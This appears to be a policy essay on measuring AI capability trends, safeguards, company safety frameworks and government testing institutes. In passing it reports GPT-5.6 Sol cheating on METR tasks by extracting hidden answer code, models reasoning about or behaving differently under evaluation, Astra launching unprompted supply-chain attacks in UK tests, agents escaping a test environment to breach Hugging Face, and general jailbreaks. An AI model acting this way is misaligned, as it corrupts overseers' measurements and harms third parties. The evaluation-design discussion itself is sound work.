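FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of very hard mathematics problems from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. At its launch in July 2025 the best model solved about 5 per cent of them, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 97.6 per cent, and Epoch declared the test saturated. Vellum, a software company that reproduces OpenAI's figures, lists 73.2 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. The test could therefore still distinguish between those two models, but not between Astra and a better one.

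The two scores come from slightly different tests. Epoch corrected FrontierMath in June 2026, after finding errors in 42 per cent of its problems across all tiers, and Tier 4 shrank from 50 problems to 43. These changes can't explain the rise from 5 to 97.6 per cent, but errors matter a lot when scores are near the top. If the answer key is wrong for one question in ten, a perfect model scores about 90 per cent and seems to be stuck.

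ARC-AGI-3, from the ARC Prize Foundation, consists of unfamiliar interactive puzzles that people can solve. When the test was released in March 2026, the best model scored 0.5 per cent. Claude Opus 5 reached 30 per cent in July, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7 per cent in September, as the foundation reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

A review every two years, at the end of 2024 and 2026, would have missed nearly all of this. FrontierMath Tier 4 did not exist at the first date and was saturated by the second. A review every five years, in 2023 and 2028, might miss both tests while they were useful. According to Epoch AI, tests tend to saturate within one to three years, so even an annual report would often have only one or two informative readings per test.

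More frequent reviews would help, but each test would still cover only a short stretch of progress. Two groups have built measures meant to continue from one stretch to the next.

### METR's time horizons

METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI models, expresses capability as a length of time. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) used 170 tasks, mostly in software. The shortest, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script, took a person seconds. A longer one, speeding up a program that tests trading strategies, took eight hours. The researchers timed skilled people on most of the tasks, then had each model try every task about eight times.

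For each model, METR fits a curve to the results:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t)))

Here p is the probability that the model completes a task, t is the time the task takes a skilled person, e is the constant of about 2.718, and ln is the natural logarithm. METR chooses h and β so that the curve best fits the model's successes and failures. The slope, β, describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and p is one half, so h is the model's 50% time horizon.

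Rearranging the formula gives a horizon of h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β) at any other success rate p. At an 80% success rate, the horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β).

On the original tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 289 minutes (4 hours 49 minutes) and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. Putting both horizons into the formula gives ln 4 = β × ln(289/27), so the slope β is 1.386/2.371, or about 0.58. Multiplying by ln 2 converts this to about 0.4 per doubling of task length.

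Each time a task doubles in length, the odds of success fall by a third. The curve predicts that Opus 4.5 completes 91 per cent of five-minute tasks, 71 per cent of one-hour tasks and 43 per cent of eight-hour tasks. Raising its success rate from one half to four fifths requires tasks about a tenth as long. A minister who heard that AI could do "five hours of work" would therefore get a misleading idea of what to rely on it for, since an office that can tolerate one failure in five could use the same model only for jobs of about half an hour.

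METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeds at about a third, always fails at another third and gives mixed results on the rest. A 50% time horizon therefore doesn't mean that a model has an even chance of completing every task near that length. Trying again helps only on the tasks with mixed results.

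Part of the gap between the 50% and 80% horizons may also come from the way the curve is fitted. Models sometimes fail trivial tasks, which makes the fitted curve shallower, raising the 50% horizon and lowering the 80% one. METR (2026) tested this by recalculating Claude Opus 4.6's horizons as if it had passed every task under 15 minutes. The 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the assumed results were better than the real ones, and the 80% horizon almost doubled to more than two hours.

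A time horizon is based on how long tasks take people, not on how long a model can work alone. METR notes that agents usually finish much faster than the people it times. Those people are also new to the project. Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers on some of METR's own software problems. A task that takes a contractor five hours could therefore take a maintainer an hour or less.

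### Where the time horizon runs out

In principle a time horizon has no maximum, but METR can only measure it with the tasks it has. In January 2026 METR (2026) released Time Horizon 1.1, a larger suite of 228 tasks. Of the 31 tasks that were eight hours or longer, METR had timed people on only five and estimated the rest. In its progress report for February, METR (2026) already described the suite as nearly saturated. Since May it has warned that measurements above 16 hours on this suite are unreliable.

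The ranges became very wide well before that limit. Lee (2026) pointed out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's 95 per cent confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. When a model solves most of the hardest tasks, METR can set a lower bound on its ability but hardly any upper bound.

The fitting method also matters more when models approach the top of the test. Until March 2026, METR's calculation included a penalty on steep slopes, which made all the curves slightly too shallow and raised the 50% horizons of strong models. Correcting this cut recent values by up to 20 per cent and left many older ones almost unchanged. A reader who compared a February figure with an April one would have underestimated progress.

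Kwa and colleagues are more confident in the trend than in any single model's horizon, because an unusually easy set of tasks raises every model's horizon together. A review therefore has good reason to lead with the doubling time, though that also depends on the tasks. For models released since 2023, it was 165 days on the old suite and 131 days on the new one.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

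Epoch AI avoids human task times altogether and combines scores from many tests. Its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) borrows a method from educational testing, where examiners need to compare pupils who sat different papers. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

P is a model's expected score on a test, as a share of full marks. C is the model's capability, or ECI, and D is the test's difficulty on the same scale. The slope α is how sharply scores on that test rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the test's difficulty should score 50 per cent. Epoch estimates C for all the models, and D and α for all the tests, at the same time from a table of real scores. The scale has no natural zero or unit, so Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

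The formula shows why raw percentages are a poor guide to progress. For ARC-AGI, an earlier test in the same series as ARC-AGI-3, Epoch estimates a difficulty of 145.4 and a slope of 0.21. A model needs fewer than 5 extra ECI points to go from 50 to 73 per cent on it, but about 8 to go from 95 to 99 per cent, an improvement that would look trivial on a chart of raw scores.

An invented example shows how the index links an old test to a new one. Suppose both tests have a slope of 0.1, and their difficulties are 120 and 150. Model A, with a capability of 130, scores 73 per cent on the old test and 12 per cent on the new one. The old test is then retired, and a year later Model B takes only the new test. It scores 50 per cent, which means its capability equals the test's difficulty of 150, so B is 20 points ahead of A.

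The comparison depends on A's score of 12 per cent, which is six right answers if the new test has 50 questions. If A had got only four right through bad luck, the examiners would have put B about 24 points ahead of A. They should therefore give both tests to many models, preferably ones with middling scores on each.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) developed the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, using 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 tests, or about a fifth of all possible model-test pairs. Epoch now includes a model only if at least four of its scores fall between 10 and 90 per cent. The rule is sensible, but it will exclude the best models if too few hard tests exist, which is when their ratings would be most useful to a review.

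Epoch AI finds that the best score on its index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. When Epoch launched the index, 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's time horizon, according to its *FAQ*. At that rate, 14 points a year is a doubling about every 4.3 months, close to METR's recent estimates of about four months.

This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because both measures favour tasks that a computer can mark, and developers train their models on similar tasks. An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, suggests that the acceleration both measures recorded in 2024 could be a shared artefact. A single number also does not show specialisation. Ho and colleagues found that Anthropic's models did better on a coding test than their overall capability predicted, and worse on a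 test that involved images.

### How one model gets several scores

Even on an unchanged test, a model's score depends on choices that the headline figure doesn't show. The largest known effect comes from cheating. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected a higher rate of cheating than for any other public model it had evaluated with its usual agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

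| How METR treats cheating attempts | Sol's 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (its usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | None stated |

The top estimate is at least 24 times the bottom one. If horizons double every four months, the choice of how to score cheating shifts the estimate by about a year and a half of progress. METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. Counting cheating as failure seems right for a review meant to measure whether a model can do the work. But skill at breaking the test environment is also a capability, so the review should publish the share of runs with cheating as a separate indicator.

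The test set-up can matter almost as much. A harness is the software around a model that passes it the task, gives it tools and manages its memory. Astra scored 62.7 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 with the ARC Prize Foundation's standard harness, and 99.9 per cent on the same day with a harness that used memory features designed by OpenAI. The standard harness allows a fair comparison with other models, while the other shows what a user with the right software could achieve. If reviewers had used the lower figure one year and the higher one the next, they would have reported a large gain even though the model had not changed.

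If a test's questions and answers are online, developers may train a model on them, by accident or on purpose, and its score then partly measures memory. One check is to compare results on public and secret tasks. A gap is a reason to investigate, but doesn't prove that anyone trained on the answers. METR found that leaving out the public tasks made little difference to the 50% horizon of most models, but Opus 4.6's fell from about 12 hours to 7. Anthropic told METR it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR's simple checks found no sign of memorisation in the tasks responsible for the drop. METR suspects that the model is just good at the few optimisation tasks that happen to be public.

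Models that recognise a test can also distort a trend, either by holding back and looking less capable than they are, or by behaving better than usual and looking safer than they are. METR observed Sol reasoning about its evaluation environment. No statistical adjustment can remove this distortion, because its size is unknown and may change with each model.

### The newest results and the judgement gap

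METR published its latest results on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the new test suite includes much longer tasks and some open-ended ones. Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), citing The Information, reports that the best models, including Astra, can now finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that time horizons are doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

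Models did much worse where success depended on judgement. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A review that used only the task-length series would miss this weakness.

Critics have long complained that METR's tasks are too tidy. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* points out that a computer marks all of them and that none involves other people or agents. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares the trend with OpenAI's data on its own research work. Between June and October 2026, the length of real tasks that OpenAI's models completed at 80 per cent success grew much more slowly than extrapolations of METR's chart would predict. A review should take this seriously, and could start by labelling the METR series "software tasks that a computer can mark"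 instead of "AI capability". But the test trend still matters even if growth on messy work is slower, because breaking into a computer system also has a clear measure of success.

Public models may also lag behind the frontier. In November METR reported that Anthropic's scores on its own version of the ECI had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that the data include three internal models that are better than any public one. The blogger thezvi argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the sustained acceleration is visible only when those models are included. A global review would need to publish two trends, one for released models and one for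 whatever developers disclose about unreleased ones.

### Rules for an official series

No official body publishes a capability series of this kind, so the rules here are suggestions based on problems METR and Epoch have encountered.

More than one or two models should be run on both the old and new tests. METR's move from its old suite to Time Horizon 1.1 shows why. The figures are 50% time horizons in minutes, from before the March correction.

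| Model | Old suite | New suite | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

No single factor would convert the old figures to the new ones. If METR had retested only Opus 4.5 and raised every old figure by 11 per cent, GPT-4 would have come out at 6 minutes, but its measured value on the new suite was 3.5. Opus 4.5's horizon was twice GPT-5's on the old suite but only 1.5 times as long on the new one. Reviewers who compared GPT-5's old figure with Opus 4.5's new one would have reported a larger gain than either suite showed.

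A review could anchor its capability scale to a core set of tests. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), which tracks the price of AI services adjusted for quality, first fits its capability scale to ten well-covered tests and then adds the others without changing the scale. This keeps a new test with only a few results from distorting comparisons between older models. Models also reach the top of the core tests, so reviewers would have to replace a few at a time while keeping most of them.

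Some tasks should stay secret, with a public sample so that outsiders can judge their quality. Secrecy takes effort because testers must send the tasks to the model, often through its developer's servers. METR requires providers of open models to keep no data from its private tasks, and an official testing body could require the same of all model providers. That body should also retire and publish a share of the secret tasks each year.

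For revisions, reviewers could copy METR's public log of changes and keep the original figures visible beside it.

The reviewers should give a range for every figure and, when comparing years, for the change as well. On the new suite, GPT-5's range is 117 to 480 minutes and Opus 4.5's is 170 to 729, so the two overlap heavily. But because both models attempted the same tasks, they share much of the error, and the difference between them is more certain than the separate ranges suggest. When a model passes the top of the suite, the reviewers should record "at least 16 hours" and leave the result out of the calculated trend.

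Reviewers should also start on harder tests well before they need them. One option is a task with no top score. METR tried this with a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, comparing what AI agents and people spend to achieve the same speed-up. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that people spend about $2,500 for each 1 per cent speed-up, and that AI was better value only up to a budget that ranged from $0 to $3,300, depending on the model. Such a test can't saturate in the usual way, but it gets harder as people use up the easy improvements, so it needs a fixed starting point each year.

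### Separate series for hazardous capabilities

A general index can rise slowly while a dangerous ability rises fast. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares models, gave Astra a score of 53 on its general index, six points above GPT-5.6 Sol. The UK's AI Security Institute tested Sol and a pre-release version of Astra in a simulated computer network with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off. It counted how often each model attacked targets outside its assignment through a supply-chain attack, which means tampering with software that others will install. Sol did so in 6.3 per cent of runs and Astra in 29.2 per cent, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026).

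Those percentages reflect both ability and inclination, because nobody had told the model to attack. If next year's figure fell to 10 per cent, the model might be less capable, better behaved or more aware of being watched. An official cyber series should therefore report separately how often a model succeeds when told to attack and how often it attacks without being told.

The institute already measures progress on cyber tasks separately from general capability. Its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) reports that the newest models did better than the earlier trend implied. Epoch AI also calculates a separate cyber index, which includes security tests that its general index leaves out (*Domain-specific ECI*). The institute's work is the more natural basis for an official series because the institute can test models before release and with their safeguards off.

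Testers have to turn safeguards off to track capability. A released model may refuse to write an attack that it could write, and a thief or a determined user might get round the refusal. If testers scored refusals as failures, better filters would look like falling capability. Developers can provide the necessary access, as OpenAI did when it gave METR a version of Sol without the usual restrictions as well as the final one. The review should report results for both versions, because the difference shows how much capability the safeguards block.

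Biology also needs its own series, though it is harder to build. Testers can score a simulated computer break-in automatically, but a written exam on viruses measures only a model's knowledge. Reviewers need to know whether a novice can do the laboratory work with the model's help, and trials of that are slow and need human volunteers. A review might have new cyber results every few months and new biology results every year or two. It should give the date of each result and the model tested, because a reassuring trial of an older model reveals little about current ones.

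Publishing hazardous results in detail could help attackers choose a model. The review could keep the tasks and transcripts secret and publish only the scores, delaying publication when a developer needs time to fix a weakness. Governments would still learn how fast the hazard was growing.

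## Measuring safeguards and the government institutes that test them

A capability series shows what a model could do without safeguards. Safeguards are the measures developers use to prevent harm, such as filters that block dangerous requests, monitoring of AI agents, and security to prevent theft of the model's weights, the files needed to run it. An AI review should report on safeguards too, but "safeguards improved this year" can mean at least four different things.

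| What the indicator measures | What a reviewer looks for | Typical evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Promise | The developer has said it will guard against a risk | A signed declaration |
| Procedure | It has published how it will do so | A frontier safety framework |
| Use | It followed the procedure for a particular model | Test results released with the model, or an audit |
| Effect | The protection holds when someone independent attacks it | An outside test, or a real failure |

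A landlord can promise smoke alarms and publish a schedule for checking them, but still skip a flat. Even if he checks that flat, he can't tell whether its alarm works without testing it with smoke.

OpenAI's record shows how much the four can differ. The company signed a set of safety commitments in Seoul in 2024 and has published a framework. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) ranked it second out of twelve. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which collected evidence until 3 June 2026, put OpenAI first for risk assessment, partly because it works with a range of outside testers. That summer, OpenAI's agents got out of a test environment and broke into Hugging Face. A reader of the earlier scores would have had no warning that the containment would fail. The failure doesn't prove that OpenAI's containment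 was worse than other developers', since a developer that runs fewer such tests has fewer chances to discover weaknesses in its own.

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, fell short earlier in the chain. It signed in Seoul too, and Stelling and colleagues gave its framework 75 per cent for promising to disclose risk assessments, the same as OpenAI's and Anthropic's. Yet xAI released its Grok 4 model in July 2025 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report test results, although its framework committed it to sharing them. Its draft framework had also contained specific capability thresholds. Grok 4 exceeded the ones for cyber capabilities, and the final version, published a month later, left the thresholds out.

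### The Seoul promises and who kept them

On 21 May 2024, the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The signatories included OpenAI, Google and Meta, but also Mistral in France, Zhipu in China and the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates, according to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024).

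Each company agreed to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit of February 2025. Under the full text, reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), companies were to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable and explain how they had chosen them. They also committed, in the extreme, "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they couldn't keep the risk below those thresholds. But each company chose its own thresholds and could let its approach "evolve" as long as it gave its reasons in public.

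Counting promises on signing day would have given a score of 16 out of 16. After the deadline, a watchdog group called The Midas Project checked what the companies had published. Six had fully met the commitments, four had partly met them and six had fallen short, according to *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) from the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency. A framework can include every required part and still be vague throughout, so full compliance did not guarantee a high grade. No company earned more than a B- from the same tracker, according to Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short*.

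Four more companies have since joined, and twelve of the twenty have published frameworks, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. That 60 per cent is not comparable with the 38 per cent that the tracker found fully compliant, because it counts any framework and the tracker's figure counts only complete ones. Ten of the original 16 have published a framework, going by the list in METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, and the tracker's six and four also add up to ten. Among the original signatories, then, the apparent rise is probably due only to the change of definition.

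The International AI Safety Report also gives a count of twelve, but its count covers companies that published or updated a framework during 2025. Readers could easily confuse the two figures in a table of indicators.

### Scoring what the frameworks say

Stelling and colleagues, who work for the non-profit SaferAI, scored all twelve frameworks on 65 criteria, drawn largely from aviation, nuclear power and other high-risk industries. Each criterion was scored from 0 to 100 per cent, and a company that says it "will" do something gets a higher score than one that says it "may consider" it. Anthropic scored highest overall, at 34 per cent, and the Canadian company Cohere scored lowest, at 8 per cent. The median was 18 per cent.

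These scores are very low, though the criteria are deliberately demanding and AI risk management is a young field. A fairer comparison is with what other AI companies have already written down. A company that copied the best provision from any of the twelve frameworks on every criterion would score 51 per cent. The difference between 51 and 18 is a practice gap, and measuring it requires no outside standard of safety beyond the choice of criteria. The gap is widest for governance (who decides, who can object and who checks), where the best provisions together score 75 per cent and the median company scores 20.

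Stelling and colleagues acknowledge most of the method's limits. They score whether a framework includes a process, so a company could get good marks for defining a threshold that is too high to catch anything. SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third. Stelling and colleagues disclose this, but an official review should not let anyone score a framework they helped write.

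Scorecards that cover different things also rank companies differently. Stelling and colleagues, who scored only the frameworks, put Meta (21 per cent) just ahead of Google DeepMind (20 per cent). AI Lab Watch, which also counts things like research and model cards, gave DeepMind the same 20 per cent but Meta only 5. A minister who saw only one of these rankings would not know that the order depends on what the scorers counted.

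### Anthropic's rewrite

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, introduced in 2023, was the first framework of its kind. The 34 per cent score was for version 2.2, from May 2025. Anthropic replaced that version with 3.0 in February 2026, and METR's *Published company policies* lists four more versions since then, three of them from April and May. Even a careful score of a framework can therefore go out of date within weeks of publication.

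Anthropic's new safety policy dropped a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. The company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

Anthropic had a framework both before and after a central promise became conditional, so a count of companies with a framework stayed the same. A government could not have learned about the change from that count.

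The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or voided pledges to pause, and that some of the four companies made their pledges depend on what competitors do. Its reviewers described a "moving goalpost", though all four companies still have frameworks.

One argument for the rewrite is that the new text is more honest if Anthropic would not have stopped while a rival carried on. A promise that everyone expects a company to break is worth little. The institute's reviewers also credit Anthropic with a comparatively detailed framework that commits it to outside audits. It is less clear whether the change is compatible with the Seoul commitments, which let approaches evolve but also contain the promise not to develop or deploy at all.

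An AI review could track perhaps ten specific commitments without settling that argument, recording each as unconditional, conditional or absent, with the date of every change. Anthropic's entry for a commitment to pause would have changed from "unconditional" to "conditional on competitors" in February 2026. Reviewers would also need the companies to publish change logs with reasons. Without these, as Stelling and colleagues point out, outsiders can't easily tell a sensible adaptation from a retreat.

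### The AI Safety Index and its grades

The most prominent company scorecard is the index published by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that has campaigned for a pause in AI development and so is not neutral on that subject. For the July 2026 edition, its staff gathered public documents, benchmark results and company survey answers on nine developers and arranged them under 37 indicators. Seven outside experts then graded each company in six domains and could weight the indicators as they liked. The published grades are averages of the experts' grades.

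| Domain | Indicators | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 6 | C+ | C+ | C+ |
| Current harms | 9 | B- | C | C |
| Safety frameworks | 4 | B- | C+ | C |
| Existential safety | 4 | D+ | D+ | D |
| Governance and accountability | 4 | B | C | C- |
| Information sharing | 10 | B+ | B- | B- |

Anthropic received an overall grade of C+ and the other two leaders a C, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). All three leaders do best on information sharing and worst on existential safety, which concerns their plans for controlling much more powerful systems. The overall grade averages these with promises, procedures and some evidence of use. A company could raise it by publishing more about safeguards that work no better than before, so the domain grades are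 far more useful for a stocktake than the average.

The letter grades also exaggerate small differences. Anthropic scored 2.66, OpenAI 2.28 and DeepMind 2.01, according to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026). On the institute's scale, a B- starts at 2.7, a C+ at 2.3 and a C at 2.0. If one or two reviewers had scored Anthropic and OpenAI slightly higher and DeepMind slightly lower, all three companies would have received different letters. A headline next year about OpenAI "rising to C+" could reflect a gain of only 0.02 points.

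Comparisons between editions need the same caution. The first index, in 2024, covered six companies, and an earlier edition that Stelling and colleagues describe had 33 indicators instead of 37. The experts grade against absolute standards, which helps, but a different panel can apply the same standard more strictly. An official version could ask the new panel to regrade two or three of last year's files without telling it the old grades. If the new grades were a third of a point lower, the reviewers would know that a fall of that size in this year's figures was mostly due to the change of panel.

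### Whether the protections hold

Indicators of effect are the most valuable and the rarest. Nine of the twelve companies that Stelling and colleagues assessed scored 10 per cent or less on letting outsiders repeat their tests of safeguards. None of the twelve commits to letting outside testers publish their findings without interference.

The UK's AI Security Institute has published some of the clearest results. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, it said its testers had found a general way past the safeguards of every system they examined. Whether testers can get past the safeguards is therefore nearly useless as a yes-or-no indicator, because the answer would be the same every year, as with a saturated benchmark. But the institute also recorded how long its experts took. Getting past the protections against biological misuse took them about ten minutes on one model and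 more than seven hours on another released six months later.

That is roughly a fortyfold improvement, and it matters because most people will give up long before seven hours. It would matter much less against an organised group with a few weeks to spare, or against anyone who got the method from somebody else. The comparison also covers only two models and one hazard, so it can't support a claim about the industry.

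The hours experts need to break a model's safeguards would still make a decent indicator if the testers kept retesting older models. Suppose last year's model took seven hours to break and this year's also takes seven. If the same testers now need only two hours for last year's model, they have become better at breaking safeguards, and this year's model is more than three times as hard to break as last year's. Without the retest, the reviewers would see two equal times and miss the improvement.

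Any such series should also separate open models from closed ones and report results by language. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reports that once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can do almost nothing to prevent misuse, because others can retrain the model for harmful purposes. An average across open and closed models would therefore hide the weakest safeguards. The panel also reports that models produce unsafe outputs more readily in languages with little digital text than in English. A safeguard that works in English may fail in those languages, so the reviewers should repeat at least part of each test in several languages.

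### What would count as adopting the White House accord

The next promise to measure is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the heads of six companies signed on 29 September 2026. NDTV Profit's *"Robust Internal Control"* lists the companies as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, though Trump called it "morally binding". It includes internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to "self-police" AI development* (2026).

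If signing counts as adoption, all six companies adopted the accord on the day they signed it, and the indicator can never improve. Some had already adopted parts of it if a published plan is enough. The 2025 framework scores are a useful baseline. OpenAI scored 90 per cent for a board committee that can reverse management decisions on safety, but OpenAI, Meta and Nvidia all scored nothing for internal audit. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI each scored 10 per cent for outside audit. A reviewer should not credit the accord with OpenAI's board committee, which existed a year earlier, but an internal audit function at Meta or Nvidia would be new.

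A stricter test would require each company to name its auditor, publish the scope of the audit and release at least a summary of the results for a named model. The scope matters most. Anthropic's 2025 policy promised an outside review about once a year but limited it to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". Such a review can confirm that staff ran the required tests and filed the reports, which is good evidence that the safeguards are used but not that they work.

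A review could therefore report four figures for the accord: how many companies have signed, how many have published a plan that adds to their earlier practice, how many have had a named model audited, and how many have had their safeguards independently tested. Six companies have signed. Reviewers should set the criteria for the other three figures before the companies report.

### The institutes that do the testing

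Testing whether safeguards work for the most dangerous capabilities is mainly a job for government institutes, which can handle secret material and have no product to sell. At the Bletchley summit in 2023, several AI companies agreed to let the new British institute test their models before release, as Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* reports. More countries have since set up such institutes, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026).

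Ten of these institutes, or their governments, belong to a network that began in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. In December 2025 the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science and made the UK its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The AI Security Institute (2026) lists the members as Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. China, which has several leading developers, is not a member.

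The members are hard to compare, even on simple measures. The three best-documented ones show why.

- The UK set up its institute's forerunner in 2023 with an initial £100 million, and the institute had more than 100 technical staff by 2025. It has no legal power to demand a model. Its access is nevertheless among the best anywhere, as its pre-release tests of GPT-6 Astra showed.
- The American body, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is part of a standards agency. Congress allowed it up to $10 million for 2024. It has worked through voluntary agreements, the first of them with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024.
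- The EU's AI Office had more than 125 staff in 2025, but these included lawyers, economists and policy specialists as well as technical experts. It has by far the strongest powers. Under the EU AI Act, since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model itself and fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover.

The EU has slightly more staff than the UK, but that compares a regulator's whole office with a team of testers. The budgets cover different periods and different jobs. Legal powers don't show how much access an institute gets either, because a company may show a friendly institute more than it would show a regulator who can fine it. But the company can withdraw voluntary access, and is most likely to do so when the results are bad.

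Some members of the network have far fewer resources than others. *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, from the Washington think tank IAPS, suggests joint funding to pay for a secretariat and help members that lack the resources to take part. A count of ten members doesn't show this difference, since an institute with five staff counts the same as one with a hundred.

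### What counts of staff and money leave out

The UN's scientific panel has made a broader version of this complaint. It writes that standard measures of a country's AI capacity count inputs such as investments, training programmes and institutions, but miss the supporting environment and the deliberate development of people's skills that effective governance depends on. It also found more than 40 types of AI governance instrument in use, whose real-world effects are rarely measured. Some have no measurement tools, and others have tools that cover only inputs.

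The panel was writing about AI capacity and governance in general, but its criticism fits safety institutes well. A government can double an institute's budget while developers still send the institute models only two days before launch. It can also pass an impressive law and then fail to hire anyone who understands the models.

A review should still include inputs, because they are easy to collect, change before results do, and reveal sudden budget cuts. An institute that has excellent results this year but has lost half its staff probably won't have excellent results next year. But governments should use inputs to explain outcomes, and measure the outcomes with separate indicators.

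### Outcome measures for institutes

Three outcomes seem most worth tracking: the share of frontier releases that an institute tested before launch, how long it had to test them, and the share of its serious findings that the developer acted on. No network or treaty requires anyone to report these. The numbers in the example are invented.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Institutes in the network | 10 | 14 |
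| Frontier releases | 10 | 20 |
| Tested by an institute before launch | 6 | 9 |
| Share tested | 60% | 45% |
| Median working days with the model before launch | 15 | 8 |
| Serious findings | 30 | 60 |
| Fixed before launch, confirmed by a retest | 21 | 27 |
| Share fixed | 70% | 45% |

Every count in this table went up, with more institutes, tests, findings and fixes. But a new model in year 2 was less likely to get a government test, testers had about half as long, and developers launched with a larger share of known problems unfixed. A report on inputs alone would have made the year look better than it was.

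Each measure can mislead. The share of frontier releases tested depends on which models count as frontier, so the reviewers need to fix a rule beforehand, such as including any model within a certain distance of the top of a capability index. If three institutes test the same model, it counts as one release. The share also excludes models that never reach the public and risks that arise inside a company, as in the Hugging Face breach. The Future of Life Institute has urged OpenAI to assess the risks of internal use before its staff use a model widely. A second figure should therefore cover models that an institute tested before broad internal use.

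The number of days testers have with a model is a poor measure on its own, because access and staffing matter too. The review should also report the testers' working hours and whether they could switch the safeguards off.

The share of findings acted on is the most informative measure and the easiest to game. An institute trying to look influential could report many trivial faults that the developer would fix anyway, while a developer could fix the easy ones and argue about the rest. The measure should therefore include only serious findings, with severity set before the developer replies, and count a finding as acted on only when a retest confirms the fix. A developer may also have a good reason to reject a finding, so reviewers should record such cases separately as "disputed". A share of 100 per cent might mean that the institute raises only points it knows the developer will accept.

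The institutes could publish all of this without describing any weakness. They could also report only totals for the network, so that companies need not fear being named for a bad result. But a government deciding whether to trust a particular model would learn little from a total.

Most countries have neither a frontier developer nor an institute that can test frontier models, so they would always score zero on these measures. A more useful indicator for them is whether the government can get a competent answer about a model's risks from any source, and how many weeks that takes. A government in East Africa, for instance, might want to know whether a popular model helps fraudsters run mobile money scams in Swahili. Kenya's membership of the network might shorten its wait, and a review could check this by counting members' requests for tests in their own languages and the share that another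 institute completes within, say, three months.

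## Measuring how concentrated computing power is

Safety institutes can only test models from developers they know about. Training a frontier model takes an enormous amount of compute, so an AI review could track how the world's compute is divided. That would help show who could train such a model, how many companies or governments a rule must cover, and who depends on whose machines.

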